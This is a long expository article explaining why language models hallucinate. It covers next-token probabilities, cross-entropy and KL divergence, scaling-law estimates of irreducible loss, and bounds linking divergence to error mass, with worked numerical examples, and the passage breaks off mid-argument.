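# Cross-entropy training, KL divergence and hallucination in language models

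## Language models, tokens and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given any preceding text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of existing writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use those probabilities to build their answers one word or piece of a word at a time. Some of the answers are fluent and specific but false, and researchers call these hallucinations.

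*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports another test by the same four researchers, who asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered with a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials are not PGGB. All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots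 replied that it didn't know or asked for more context. The researchers write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but that the problem persists in the best ones.

### Next-token probabilities and the chain rule

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are often split into more. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. The context is everything before the next token, including the prompt, which is the user's question or instruction. In one of the textbook's examples, the context is "so long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your".

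The network doesn't produce these probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one raw score, z, for every token in the vocabulary, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$q(\text{token } i \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since e to any power is positive, every token has a probability above zero, and so does every text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model with this property must hallucinate with some positive probability. This is trivial, since one falsehood in a trillion answers would satisfy it, so they try to bound the rate of hallucination.

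To get from single tokens to whole texts, one multiplies. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a text as the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

$$q(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

In the textbook's chapter on the simplest language models, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, work this through on 9,332 sentences that people typed or spoke to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. Their model is a bigram model, which looks back only one word, so a program can fill in its probabilities by counting. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in the sentences and "want" follows it 827 times, which gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". For the four-token sentence "i want english food" the product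 is

$$0.25 \times 0.33 \times 0.0011 \times 0.5 \times 0.68 \approx 0.000031$$

The first factor is the probability that a sentence begins with "i", and the last is the probability that it stops after "food". Without that stopping probability, the probabilities of all one-word sentences would sum to one, as would those of all two-word sentences, so the model would not define a single distribution over sentences of every length.

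Replacing "english" with "chinese" changes two of the factors, to 0.0065 and 0.52, and raises the product to about 0.00019, roughly six times as much. The difference reflects what people in Berkeley asked for. The calculation does not take truth into account, and neither sentence is truer than the other.

A large language model differs from this toy mainly in that it conditions on a much longer context, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. That is far too long for counting, so a neural network estimates the probabilities, which multiply as before. To produce an answer, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats until a special end token comes up. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, which is about what one would expect if it had spread its probability over many dates.

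Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, so generating text token by token doesn't limit which distributions a model can represent. Kalai and Vempala therefore reject token-by-token generation as a statistical explanation for hallucination. They allow that it may matter for computational reasons. Once a model starts a sentence such as "Adam Kalai was born on", it has to finish it, and a particular network may be unable to compute in time which beginnings have no true ending.

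### Pretraining and post-training

Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developers run text, much of it from the web, through the network and keep adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the cross-entropy, which brings the model's distribution, q, closer in KL divergence to the data distribution, p, the probabilities with which texts occur in the source of the training data. Statisticians call this task density estimation or density modelling.

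Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and this is not always the same as answering. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on GPT in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. The model continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is useless as help but defensible as a prediction, since such requests often come in lists.

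Post-training is everything after that. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but only those of good responses to instructions. Next, in preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the model receives a reward for each correct result. Instruction tuning is still density modelling, on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. The later stages train the model to raise a score, whether or not its probabilities match the frequencies in any existing text.

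DeepSeek-V3 and the three chatbots in the opening examples had all been through post-training before they were asked about birthdays or acronyms, so their wrong answers alone don't show which training stage is responsible.

### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation around 2019, where it meant a translation that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it happened to be true. As chatbots became widespread, people began using it for factual errors in general. There is still no agreed definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination"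 in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

That minority sense is the one that fits the birthday and PGGB cases, and it is close to the Merriam-Webster definition that Kalai and Vempala quote: "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". A hallucination, then, is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true.

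A hallucination must be plausible, so nonsense does not count. Kalai and Vempala remark that hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models, an older type that looks back only two words and mostly generated gibberish. In their mathematical treatment, Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible texts, which they divide into a valid set V and an error set E. The model's error mass, written q(E), is the total probability it places on E. When E contains the plausible falsehoods, the error mass is a hallucination rate.

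The phrase "as if it were true" excludes abstentions such as "I don't know", which the four authors count as valid answers. Kim and colleagues also argue for separating expressions of doubt from confident errors, because only the former warn the reader to check. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should make this distinction, but only four said that their own work had done so. Many published "hallucination rates" may therefore include admissions of ignorance.

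Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors by whether the model contains the right answer. They repeat the question with different wording, instructions and settings for choosing tokens, without adding hints. If any variant produces the correct answer, they label the error a semantic illusion. The name refers to a well-known trick question. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. If every variant produces a confident error, they label it a confabulation. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. More paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to illusion but not the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on what the model cannot retrieve.

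An older distinction classifies hallucinations by what they conflict with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, including any document in it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article in which a company misses analysts' expectations and a summary in which it exceeds them. Kalai and colleagues also classify counting errors as intrinsic. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with something outside the prompt, as the three birthdays do. Claude's expansion of PGGB is arguably both, because it is factually wrong and doesn't fit the letters in the question.

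Researchers disagree about what the "something outside" should be for extrinsic errors. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, uses the training data. Suppose a model whose data end in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false but agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but still an intrinsic hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' results on pretraining hold under either definition of extrinsic error, because they assume the training data contain no false statements, so a false output cannot agree with the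 data.

Fiction also complicates the definition of hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this answer a hallucination, but a researcher on factual questions would not. Liu and colleagues propose specifying a reference world against which to judge each claim, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. A user who asks for a new Holmes story has chosen a world in which invented streets and clients are not errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar allowance for creative writing, where additions to the prompt may be what the user wants. Requested fiction is therefore not hallucination, though an invented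 court case in a legal brief is.

Some theoretical work uses a simpler definition. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, start from a target language K, a set of strings that represents everything correct. The training data come from a distribution whose support, the set of strings with more than zero probability, is exactly K. Any output outside K is a hallucination. This is narrower than the everyday sense because Kalavasis and colleagues explicitly exclude errors copied from the data. If the training source contains the sentence "The Earth is flat", a model that repeats it has not hallucinated. The definition is also wider than the everyday sense because it counts gibberish, which lies outside K. It ignores how probable each string in K is, so a model could output one true sentence a thousand times too often without hallucinating.

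*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) also uses a target language, K, and measures how often errors occur over time. At each step, the algorithm receives one new correct string and must output a string it has not yet seen. Its hallucination rate is the long-run fraction of steps at which the output falls outside K. An algorithm can make infinitely many errors and still have a rate of zero, for example if it errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because the fraction of steps with errors shrinks towards zero. A proof that hallucination is avoidable or unavoidable can therefore depend on which of these definitions it uses.

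On the plainer definition, Kalai and colleagues hold that base models produce errors because developers fit them to the distribution of language, and that this would happen even if every training text were true. But a model q that exactly matched an error-free data distribution p would have the lowest possible pretraining loss and place no probability on falsehoods, since q(E) = p(E) = 0. How, then, could training a model to minimise this loss lead to false statements, and does behaviour like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays follow from it?

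## Why minimising cross-entropy minimises KL divergence

To see what the pretraining loss measures, consider the context "The capital of Australia is". Suppose the next word in the source of the training text is "Canberra" 90% of the time, "Sydney" 8% and something else 2%, and a partly trained model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The numbers are invented, and treating all other words as one outcome keeps the arithmetic short.

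### Entropy, cross-entropy and the gap between them

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Under p, "Canberra" has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and "Sydney" 2.526. Rarer outcomes have larger values, and a certain outcome would have zero. The entropy of p is its average surprisal:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

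The entropy here is 0.90 × 0.105 + 0.08 × 2.526 + 0.02 × 3.912, or 0.375 nats. It depends only on the text, not on the model, and is high wherever many continuations are about equally common.

Cross-entropy brings the model in. The outcomes still occur with the frequencies in p, but q supplies the surprisals:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

This comes to 0.90 × 0.357 + 0.08 × 1.609 + 0.02 × 2.303, or 0.496 nats, and it is the pretraining loss for this context. It exceeds the entropy by 0.121 nats. That excess is the KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951:

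$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits into Σ p log p, which is −H(p), and −Σ p log q, which is H(p,q). Rearranging gives the identity on which the rest of the subject depends:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

This argument requires the source to have finite entropy and the model to give some probability to everything that can occur in the source. Softmax meets the second condition because it never outputs an exact zero.

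### Gibbs' inequality and the shared gradient

In the example, "Canberra" contributes 0.226 to the divergence, "Sydney" contributes −0.073 and the rest −0.032. The last two are negative because the model gives those outcomes more probability than they have in the text. By Gibbs' inequality, the sum of all the terms is never negative.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms states that the average of the logs is at most the log of the average. (The logs of 1 and 4 average to log 2, while the log of their average is log 2.5.) Apply it to the ratio q(x)/p(x), averaging with weights p(x) over the outcomes that p allows:

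$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_{p(x)>0} p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log\sum_{p(x)>0} p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \log\sum_{p(x)>0} q(x) \;\le\; \log 1 = 0$$

So the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if both inequalities are equalities. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, Jensen's step is an equality only when q/p is the same for every outcome with positive probability under p. The final step is an equality only when q assigns no probability to any other outcome. Since p and q each sum to one, the ratio must then be 1, so q = p.

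Training changes the model's parameters, θ, and H(p) does not contain them. Its derivative is zero, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta H(p,q_\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(p\|q_\theta)$$

If a developer could compute the KL divergence and trained on it instead of cross-entropy, they would make the same updates and end up with the same model. Even if no setting of the parameters reproduces p, the network with the lowest cross-entropy is the one with the smallest divergence from p. The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(q‖p) generally differs from KL(p‖q).

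At the last layer, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score of token i is q(i) − p(i). For the Australian example, that is −0.20 for "Canberra", +0.12 for "Sydney" and +0.08 for the rest. Training moves scores against the derivative, so it raises the score of "Canberra" and lowers the others. Once the model's probability for "Sydney" has fallen to 0.08, the derivative for that token is zero and training stops lowering its score.

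The best possible model by this measure therefore still outputs "Sydney" 8% of the time if software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A model that put 0.99 on "Canberra" and 0.005 on each alternative would name the right city more often, but its loss would be 0.539 nats, worse than the partly trained model's 0.496.

Training can produce falsehoods this way, but only if the data contains "Sydney", so this cannot explain errors by a model trained only on true text.

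### Maximum likelihood, codes and honest forecasts

Statisticians arrive at the same loss through maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. Suppose 100 texts contain the sentence about Australia, with 90 "Canberra", 8 "Sydney" and 2 others. The probability that a model assigns to these 100 outcomes, in their order, is

$$q(\text{Canberra})^{90} \times q(\text{Sydney})^{8} \times q(\text{other})^{2}$$

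The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, divided by 100. The probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 therefore have both the lowest loss and the highest likelihood. Their loss is 0.1207 lower than the partly trained model's, so they make the 100 outcomes about 170,000 times more probable (e^(100 × 0.1207)).

The loss also measures how much space outcomes take to store. The best code for q uses about −log₂ q(x) bits for an outcome x, so a better predictor gives a smaller file. Over a long file, records of how the Australian sentence continues would need an average of 0.541 bits each with a code designed for p, and 0.715 with one designed for the partly trained model. The extra 0.174 bits are the KL divergence, expressed in bits. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, write the identity for entire generated texts and also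 interpret the divergence as extra bits.

The loss can also be described as a scoring rule, a term from weather forecasting, and this third description best explains why the 8% remains. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea at least as far back as a 1952 article by the statistician I. J. Good. The logarithmic score, −log q(x), is strictly proper by Gibbs' inequality, because if the outcomes follow p, the expected penalty is lowest only at q = p.

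Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty were 1 − q(x), the probability a model failed to put on the actual next word. In the Australian example, a model that matched the text would have an average penalty of 0.183, while one that always output "Canberra" would have 0.10. Training on this penalty would therefore drive the probability of "Sydney" to zero, along with that of every minority continuation of every other sentence, true or false. Developers who choose cross-entropy get models that keep the minority continuations, because it rewards a model for giving them the same probability they have in the text.

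Cross-entropy isn't the only strictly proper choice. Gneiting and Raftery show that every regular strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function and has its own version of entropy and divergence. For the logarithmic score, these are Shannon's entropy and the KL divergence. The Brier score is also strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). All strictly proper rules have the same ideal forecast, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. The choice of the logarithm therefore matters for real language models, which are all imperfect forecasters.

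### From one token to a whole text

So far p and q have described a single next word. Hallucinations are usually statements several tokens long, so the useful question is whether low loss at each token also brings the distribution over whole texts close to its source. It does, and the logarithm is the reason. The chain rule of probability writes p(x) and q(x) as products of next-token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the ratio of those products into a sum:

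$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here x with the subscript <t stands for all the tokens before position t. Now average both sides over texts from p. At each position, average over the next token while holding the context fixed, which gives the KL divergence for that context. Then average over contexts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

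By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence over whole texts is the sum of the expected next-token divergences. A model that learns only to predict the next token is therefore also fitting the distribution of complete documents. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) write the mean per-token loss as the mean entropy of the next token given its context plus the mean divergence.

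The contexts in this formula come from p, meaning real text. Suppose that after the partly trained model's first word, its divergence on the following word is 0.05 nats if that first word was "Canberra", 1.0 if it was "Sydney" and 0.5 otherwise. The total over both words is

$$0.121 + 0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.08 \times 1.0 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.256 \text{ nats}$$

The model predicts poorly after "Sydney", and the training loss weights those errors by 0.08, the frequency of "Sydney" in the data. But the model outputs "Sydney" 20% of the time when it generates text, so it has to continue from "Sydney" two and a half times as often in its own text as in the training data.

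A context that never occurs in the source has zero weight. Waghmare and Ziegel prove a general theorem which implies that minimising a strictly proper score over pairs of contexts and outcomes recovers the true conditional distribution for almost every context, meaning with probability one under the distribution of contexts. The loss does not constrain the network's predictions for the remaining contexts, which depend on how it generalises from the contexts that did occur.

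The divergence also adds up across tokens. A gap of 0.01 nats per token is small, but over 1,000 tokens it comes to 10 nats, so the source typically gives such a text a probability about 22,000 times higher than the model does. Ahmed and Singh examine whether a small gap per token keeps the entropy of a model's own output close to its loss on real text. The known bound on the difference between the two gives no useful guarantee for long texts, even when the gap per token is as small as one over the length of the text.

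### A fixed corpus and the source behind it

All of this concerns p, the source. Developers have no access to p itself, only to a finite collection of texts from it. Write p̂ for the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n texts in the corpus a probability of 1/n. The average loss on the corpus is H(p̂,q), and the identity applies to it as well:

$$H(\hat p, q) = H(\hat p) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\|q)$$

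By Gibbs' inequality, the training loss is lowest when q = p̂. This model has memorised its corpus, so it generates each training text with equal probability and gives every other text a probability of zero. Its loss on a new document is therefore infinite. With a billion different documents of 1,000 tokens each, its training loss would be log(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, per document. That is about 0.02 nats per token, roughly a hundredth of a good language model's loss on ordinary text. If the corpus contained no errors, the model would never produce one, but it could not respond to a prompt it had not seen.

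Language models do not end up as memorisers of this kind, and part of the reason is that developers show them most texts only once. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, gives the argument in a few lines. The source loss is an average over texts from p, and one can exchange the average and the derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q_\theta(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

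The gradient on one random text is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the entire source, so training can follow the source's gradient on average without knowing p. The Australian example shows this for a single score, the one for "Sydney". When the text continues with "Sydney", the derivative with respect to that score is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80, and the update makes "Sydney" more probable. When the text continues with anything else, the derivative is +0.20. The first case occurs in 8% of texts and the second in 92%, so the average derivative is 0.12, which is q − p.

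The argument requires that the text be independent of the current parameters. This holds during a single pass over shuffled, independent texts, because the parameters reflect only earlier texts. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) states the standard result that going through a dataset once, in an order that does not depend on its contents, is statistically the same as drawing fresh samples from the source. On a second pass, the parameters have already moved to fit each text, and the average gradient is now the gradient of the cross-entropy under p̂. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) finds that when training repeatedly draws at random from n examples, it starts to differ from training on fresh samples at around n steps.

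*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that recent language models are usually trained on a single pass through their data. Few large runs follow this practice strictly. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, 1.24 through the company's own web collection, and less than one through its books, news and code. Web pages also contain text copied from other pages, which has the same effect as repeating the data.

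When developers repeat data, the training loss becomes misleading. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained on fewer unique tokens over more passes overfitted, so their training loss was lower but their loss on unseen text was higher. A few repeats made no significant difference. Researchers therefore judge a model on held-out text, which they keep out of training.

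Even with an unbiased gradient, training stops short of p because each step is noisy, the network has limited capacity and the training text is finite. A model trained on error-free text can therefore still make errors, even though a perfect fit to that text would make none.

### The irreducible term in scaling laws

How far short is hard to determine. Held-out text gives a good estimate of H(p,q), but the divergence is that number minus H(p), and nobody knows H(p). The common approach is to extrapolate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

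$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (This E is a number and has nothing to do with the error set E.) The middle term stands for the limits of a network of size N, and the last for having taken only one pass over D tokens. As both grow, the loss approaches E, the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues identified it with the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, "the entropy of natural text", and their fit gave 1.69 nats per token.

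In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised that figure to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, after recovering 240 of the data points from the colours of a published plot and refitting the formula. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original optimiser had stopped too early because the code averaged the fitting errors when it should have summed them. For Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the unrounded original formula gives a loss of 1.92 nats per token and an implied divergence from the source of 0.23, while the refit gives a loss of 1.97 and a divergence of 0.16. Correcting the software problem therefore removed nearly a third of the model's estimated divergence from p.

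Even with better software, the irreducible loss would remain uncertain, because very different curves can fit the same training runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fitted them at least as well as the curve from the standard method. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146. On a synthetic dataset, two fits that were both provably within 1% of the best possible differed by a factor of about 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) similarly reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but predicts worse the further one extrapolates. Estimating the irreducible loss requires extrapolating to infinite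 model size and infinite data.

Fitting the exponent is also circular, because an accurate exponent needs an accurate E, which usually comes from the same fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that for six models of the open Pythia family, leaving E out of the formula changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues take a sensible approach, assuming a floor of 0.317 nats per byte and repeating their analysis for values from 0.260 to 0.334.

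Even whether the fitted floor is well above zero depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival, Farseer, whose fitted floor is close to zero, and defends Farseer by arguing that most long contexts in a training set occur only once. Such a context has a single continuation in the data, so its empirical entropy is zero. This is true of p̂ but is weak evidence about p, because a context that occurs once in a corpus can have many possible continuations in the source. The tiny training loss of a model that memorises the corpus therefore doesn't show how low a model's loss can be on new text.

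Even if E were known exactly, it would describe one mixture of text rather than the entropy of English. For Chinchilla, that mixture was 45% DeepMind's web collection, 30% books, 10% news, 10% another web collection, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. E would also depend on the tokeniser, because longer tokens mean more nats per token for the same language, and on how much context the model can use, because extra context never increases the entropy of the next token.

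This last dependence is large enough to measure. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four models to compute code lengths for real text, which are upper bounds on its entropy. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English text, and he took his results to suggest that the entropy per character levels off at around 100 characters of context. For general web text, Scheibner and colleagues found that code lengths were falling at about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off, which is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. Code lengths for poetry were longer and did seem to level off.

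The term "irreducible loss" can also mislead about hallucination, because entropy measures variety regardless of truth. A source that produced 1,000 different true sentences equally often would have an entropy of 6.9 nats and an error mass of zero, while one that always repeated the same false sentence would have an entropy of zero. A high irreducible loss therefore doesn't mean that a model must make false statements. If the source has no errors, every false statement a model makes comes from its failure to match p. That failure adds to the reducible part of the loss, which Chinchilla's developers could only estimate, at a few tenths of a nat per token.

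## What the loss penalises heavily and what it barely penalises

The KL divergence from p to q is an average over real text, so a text that never occurs in the source adds nothing to it, whatever probability the model gives that text. If the source has no errors, this applies to every falsehood. Falsehoods then raise the loss only because probabilities sum to one, so any probability the model gives them leaves less for the texts that do occur.

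The loss therefore doesn't depend on how a model divides probability among absent texts. If two models each put 90% of their probability on real texts, in the right proportions, their losses are identical even if one puts the remaining 10% on wrong birthdays and the other puts it on random letters. The loss would also be the same for a model that put the 10% on true sentences nobody has ever written.

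Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, make the same point by rewriting cross-entropy as a form of reinforcement learning. The model picks a token and gets a reward of 1/q if it matches the text, where q is the probability it gave that token. Every other token gets a reward of zero. Wrong tokens still lose probability during training, but only because the right token's probability rises and the total must stay at one.

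### Covering and concentrating

Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence, which is an average over the model's own text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The reverse KL divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to a text with p(x) = 0, but a true statement that the model never produces adds nothing to the sum.

The difference between the forward and reverse divergences matters most when the model cannot match the source. Suppose the outcomes are numbers. In the source, 80% of them form a bell curve around 0 and 20% form another around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, but the model can only be a single bell curve. The forward divergence, KL(p‖q), is lowest when the model has the same mean and variance as the source, which gives a centre of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.1. This curve covers both peaks, but it also puts 29%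 of its probability between 3 and 7, where the source has about 0.1%. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is lowest when the model almost exactly matches the larger peak and leaves out the other, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. The forward divergence for that narrow curve is 9.5 nats, compared with 0.92 for the wide one.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard names for the two behaviours, mass-covering and mode-seeking. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the reverse KL case for any number of peaks that do not overlap. If the model can reproduce only one peak, choosing the one with the most weight minimises the divergence, which then equals minus the log of that weight.

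Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, use a similar pair of bell curves to argue that carefully selecting outputs cannot always repair a covering model. In the example above, the model's most likely output is 2, which the source produces only about a seventh as often as 0. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, call the region between the peaks the "data void", and conjecture that the probability placed there is a main reason models generate corrupted text. A large language model is far more flexible than a bell curve, so the example applies only where the network lacks the capacity or the data to separate the true texts from their neighbours. However, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* credits covering with allowing models to generate valid sentences that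 were not in the training data.

Developers could not simply switch to the reverse divergence. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it requires answers generated by the model during training. It also requires p(x) for each of those answers, and nobody knows p. If the source is error-free, the reverse divergence is infinite for every language model, because softmax gives every text some probability, so it cannot be used to rank them. *Explorative Modeling* (2026), which proposes a new pretraining method, avoids the infinite value in its reverse version by comparing the model with a blurred copy of the data. That version collapses unless the objective also rewards entropy. The formula is the sum of −Σ q log p and −H(q), and without the entropy term, the best model always produces the single most likely outcome.

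### How much error a given divergence allows

For an error-free source, one can calculate how much of the divergence comes from falsehoods. Here a text belongs to the error set E if it contains any false statement. Delete the model's probability on E, rescale the rest so that it sums to one, and call the result q_V. Every text that occurs in the source then has q(x) = (1 − q(E)) q_V(x), and substituting this into the divergence gives

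$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = -\ln(1-q(E)) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q_V)$$

The first term is the price of the errors. The second is the price of misjudging how common the true texts are, and by Gibbs' inequality it is never negative. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \ge -\ln(1-q(E)), \qquad q(E) \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$$

If the divergence is zero, so is the error mass, and a total divergence of 0.01 nats would limit the error mass to 1%. But a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token text, and the bound then allows an error mass of 99%. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of such texts contain an error would require a divergence of about 0.00002 nats per token. The estimates for Chinchilla were 0.16 to 0.23 nats per token, or 80 to 115 nats over 500 tokens, for which the bound allows an error mass of almost 100%.

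More careful fitting may not stop the divergence from growing with length. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that even for a simple model with one adjustable parameter, there are sources for which the divergence over a whole text is likely to grow in proportion to the text's length, however the parameter is chosen from the data. They observed the same growth when training models on a graph reasoning task.

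The actual error mass can be far below this upper bound. Kalai and Vempala consider changing any language model so that it outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time. The changed model hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats per document, which is small compared with the entropy of a long document. The same change can be made to a perfect model, and a second copy of that model can be changed to output falsehoods 99% of the time. If the source never contains "yay" on its own, both copies have a divergence of exactly 4.6 nats, although their error masses are 0 and 99%. The loss alone is therefore not enough to prove that a good predictor must hallucinate, which Kalai and Vempala give as a reason for basing their proof on calibration.

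A low loss does more to ensure that a model can produce true texts than that it avoids false ones. Chen and colleagues define coverage by the share of the source's text whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N or more. They show that next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the divergence over whole texts is large. Good coverage helps developers who can generate N answers and pick the best, because the N answers will usually include good ones. But the model that outputs falsehoods 99% of the time underestimates the probability of every true text by a factor of exactly 100, so its coverage is perfect for any N above 100. It would be a reasonable starting point for a developer with a reliable way to check answers, but someone who reads only the first answer would get a falsehood 99% of the time.

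Real training text does contain errors, and then the divergence also limits how few the model can make. Gutiérrez (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, derives this by reducing each text to a yes-or-no outcome, valid or invalid, which can never increase the divergence:

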